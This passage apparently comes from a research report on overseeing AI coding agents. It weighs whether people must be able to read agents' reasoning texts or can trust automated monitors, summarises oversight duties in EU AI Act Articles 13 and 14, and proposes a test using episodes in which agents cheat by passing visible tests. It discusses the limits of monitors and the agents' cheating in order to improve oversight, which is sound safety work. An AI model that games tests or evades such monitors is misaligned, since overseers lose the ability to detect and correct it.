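One view is that people needn't follow reasoning texts if a monitor's verdicts are accurate. Mathematicians already rely on Lean's checker for proofs that nobody could read. People are also poor readers of reasoning in some respects. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment barely beat chance at identifying influential sentences. Requiring every text to be one that people can follow might make models less capable without making anyone safer.

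The comparison with Lean is imperfect because a proof checker applies fixed rules to every proof, whereas a monitor has learned from examples and may fail on a kind of misconduct those examples didn't include. People have to verify that the monitor's judgments are accurate, and keep doing so as the agents change.

Researchers can also check a monitor without relying on human reading. Li and colleagues point out that once monitors surpass people, agreement with human labels can't certify them, so researchers will need another source of truth, such as running an alleged exploit to see if it works. Developers can also plant misconduct and count how much of it the monitor catches. These methods work for misconduct that someone has thought to plant or knows how to test for.

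The opposing view is that people must be able to check at least a sample. If people read 300 randomly chosen texts that the monitor passed and find no misconduct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the texts it passes contain misconduct. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any misconduct.

Sampling also relies on people recognising misconduct when they read it. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was.

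The disagreement matters most where no test can establish the truth independently. In those cases, people reading samples may be the only outside check on a monitor, even if a weak one that mainly finds common failures. This is a good reason to keep reasoning texts readable while monitors are unproven, but not to prefer a person's verdict when a well-tested monitor is more accurate.

### What EU law requires

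Whichever view is right, the European Commission's *Article 14*, from the EU's AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for "deployers", the people or organisations that use them, to interpret their output. It also requires instructions that deployers can understand.

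Neither article mentions reasoning text. Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which could include a monitor's report. But a report that the monitor understands and the overseer doesn't would hardly meet the requirement. For some biometric identifications, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

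*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the wording of either article, but the amendment delayed their application, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 as the end of the main rollout.

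### A test for one system

A developer could test directly whether one system's reasoning texts inform its human overseers. For a coding agent, the developer would collect episodes in which hidden tests or a replay of the agent's actions can establish whether it cheated. Half the episodes should involve cheating, including some where the output passes every visible test. Models and people would then decide whether to allow the work in each episode, block it, or call for a full review. Both would lose ten points for allowing a cheat, one point for blocking honest work, and half a point for calling for a full review.

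Each person sees an episode in one of four randomly assigned forms, with the same time limit and tools:

- the agent's actions alone
- the actions and the reasoning text
- the actions and the monitor's report
- the actions, the text and the report

Model readers need only the first two forms. Comparing average payoffs between these two forms gives the text's behavioural value for each kind of reader. The researchers should weight the results to reflect how rare cheating is in real use, and report separately on episodes where the monitor was wrong.

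| Result | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The text helps people about as much as models | People can check the monitor by reading samples |
| Only the report helps people, and they often reject wrong reports | People can use the monitor and catch some of its mistakes |
| The report helps people on average, but they accept wrong reports too | Oversight is only as good as the monitor |
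| Neither the text nor the report helps people | The reasoning informs models but not these overseers |

A study would need about 290 independent decisions on cheating episodes in each group to detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of cheating that people catch. With four groups and an equal number of decisions on honest episodes, the total is about 2,300 decisions, or just under 400 hours at ten minutes each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same person or about the same episode aren't independent.

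The three companies in the audit already run the part of this test that uses models when they report how much reasoning text improves monitoring. They would have to add people and repeat the test when the agent changes substantially. Between full tests, they could replace the people with a model whose decisions had matched the human results.
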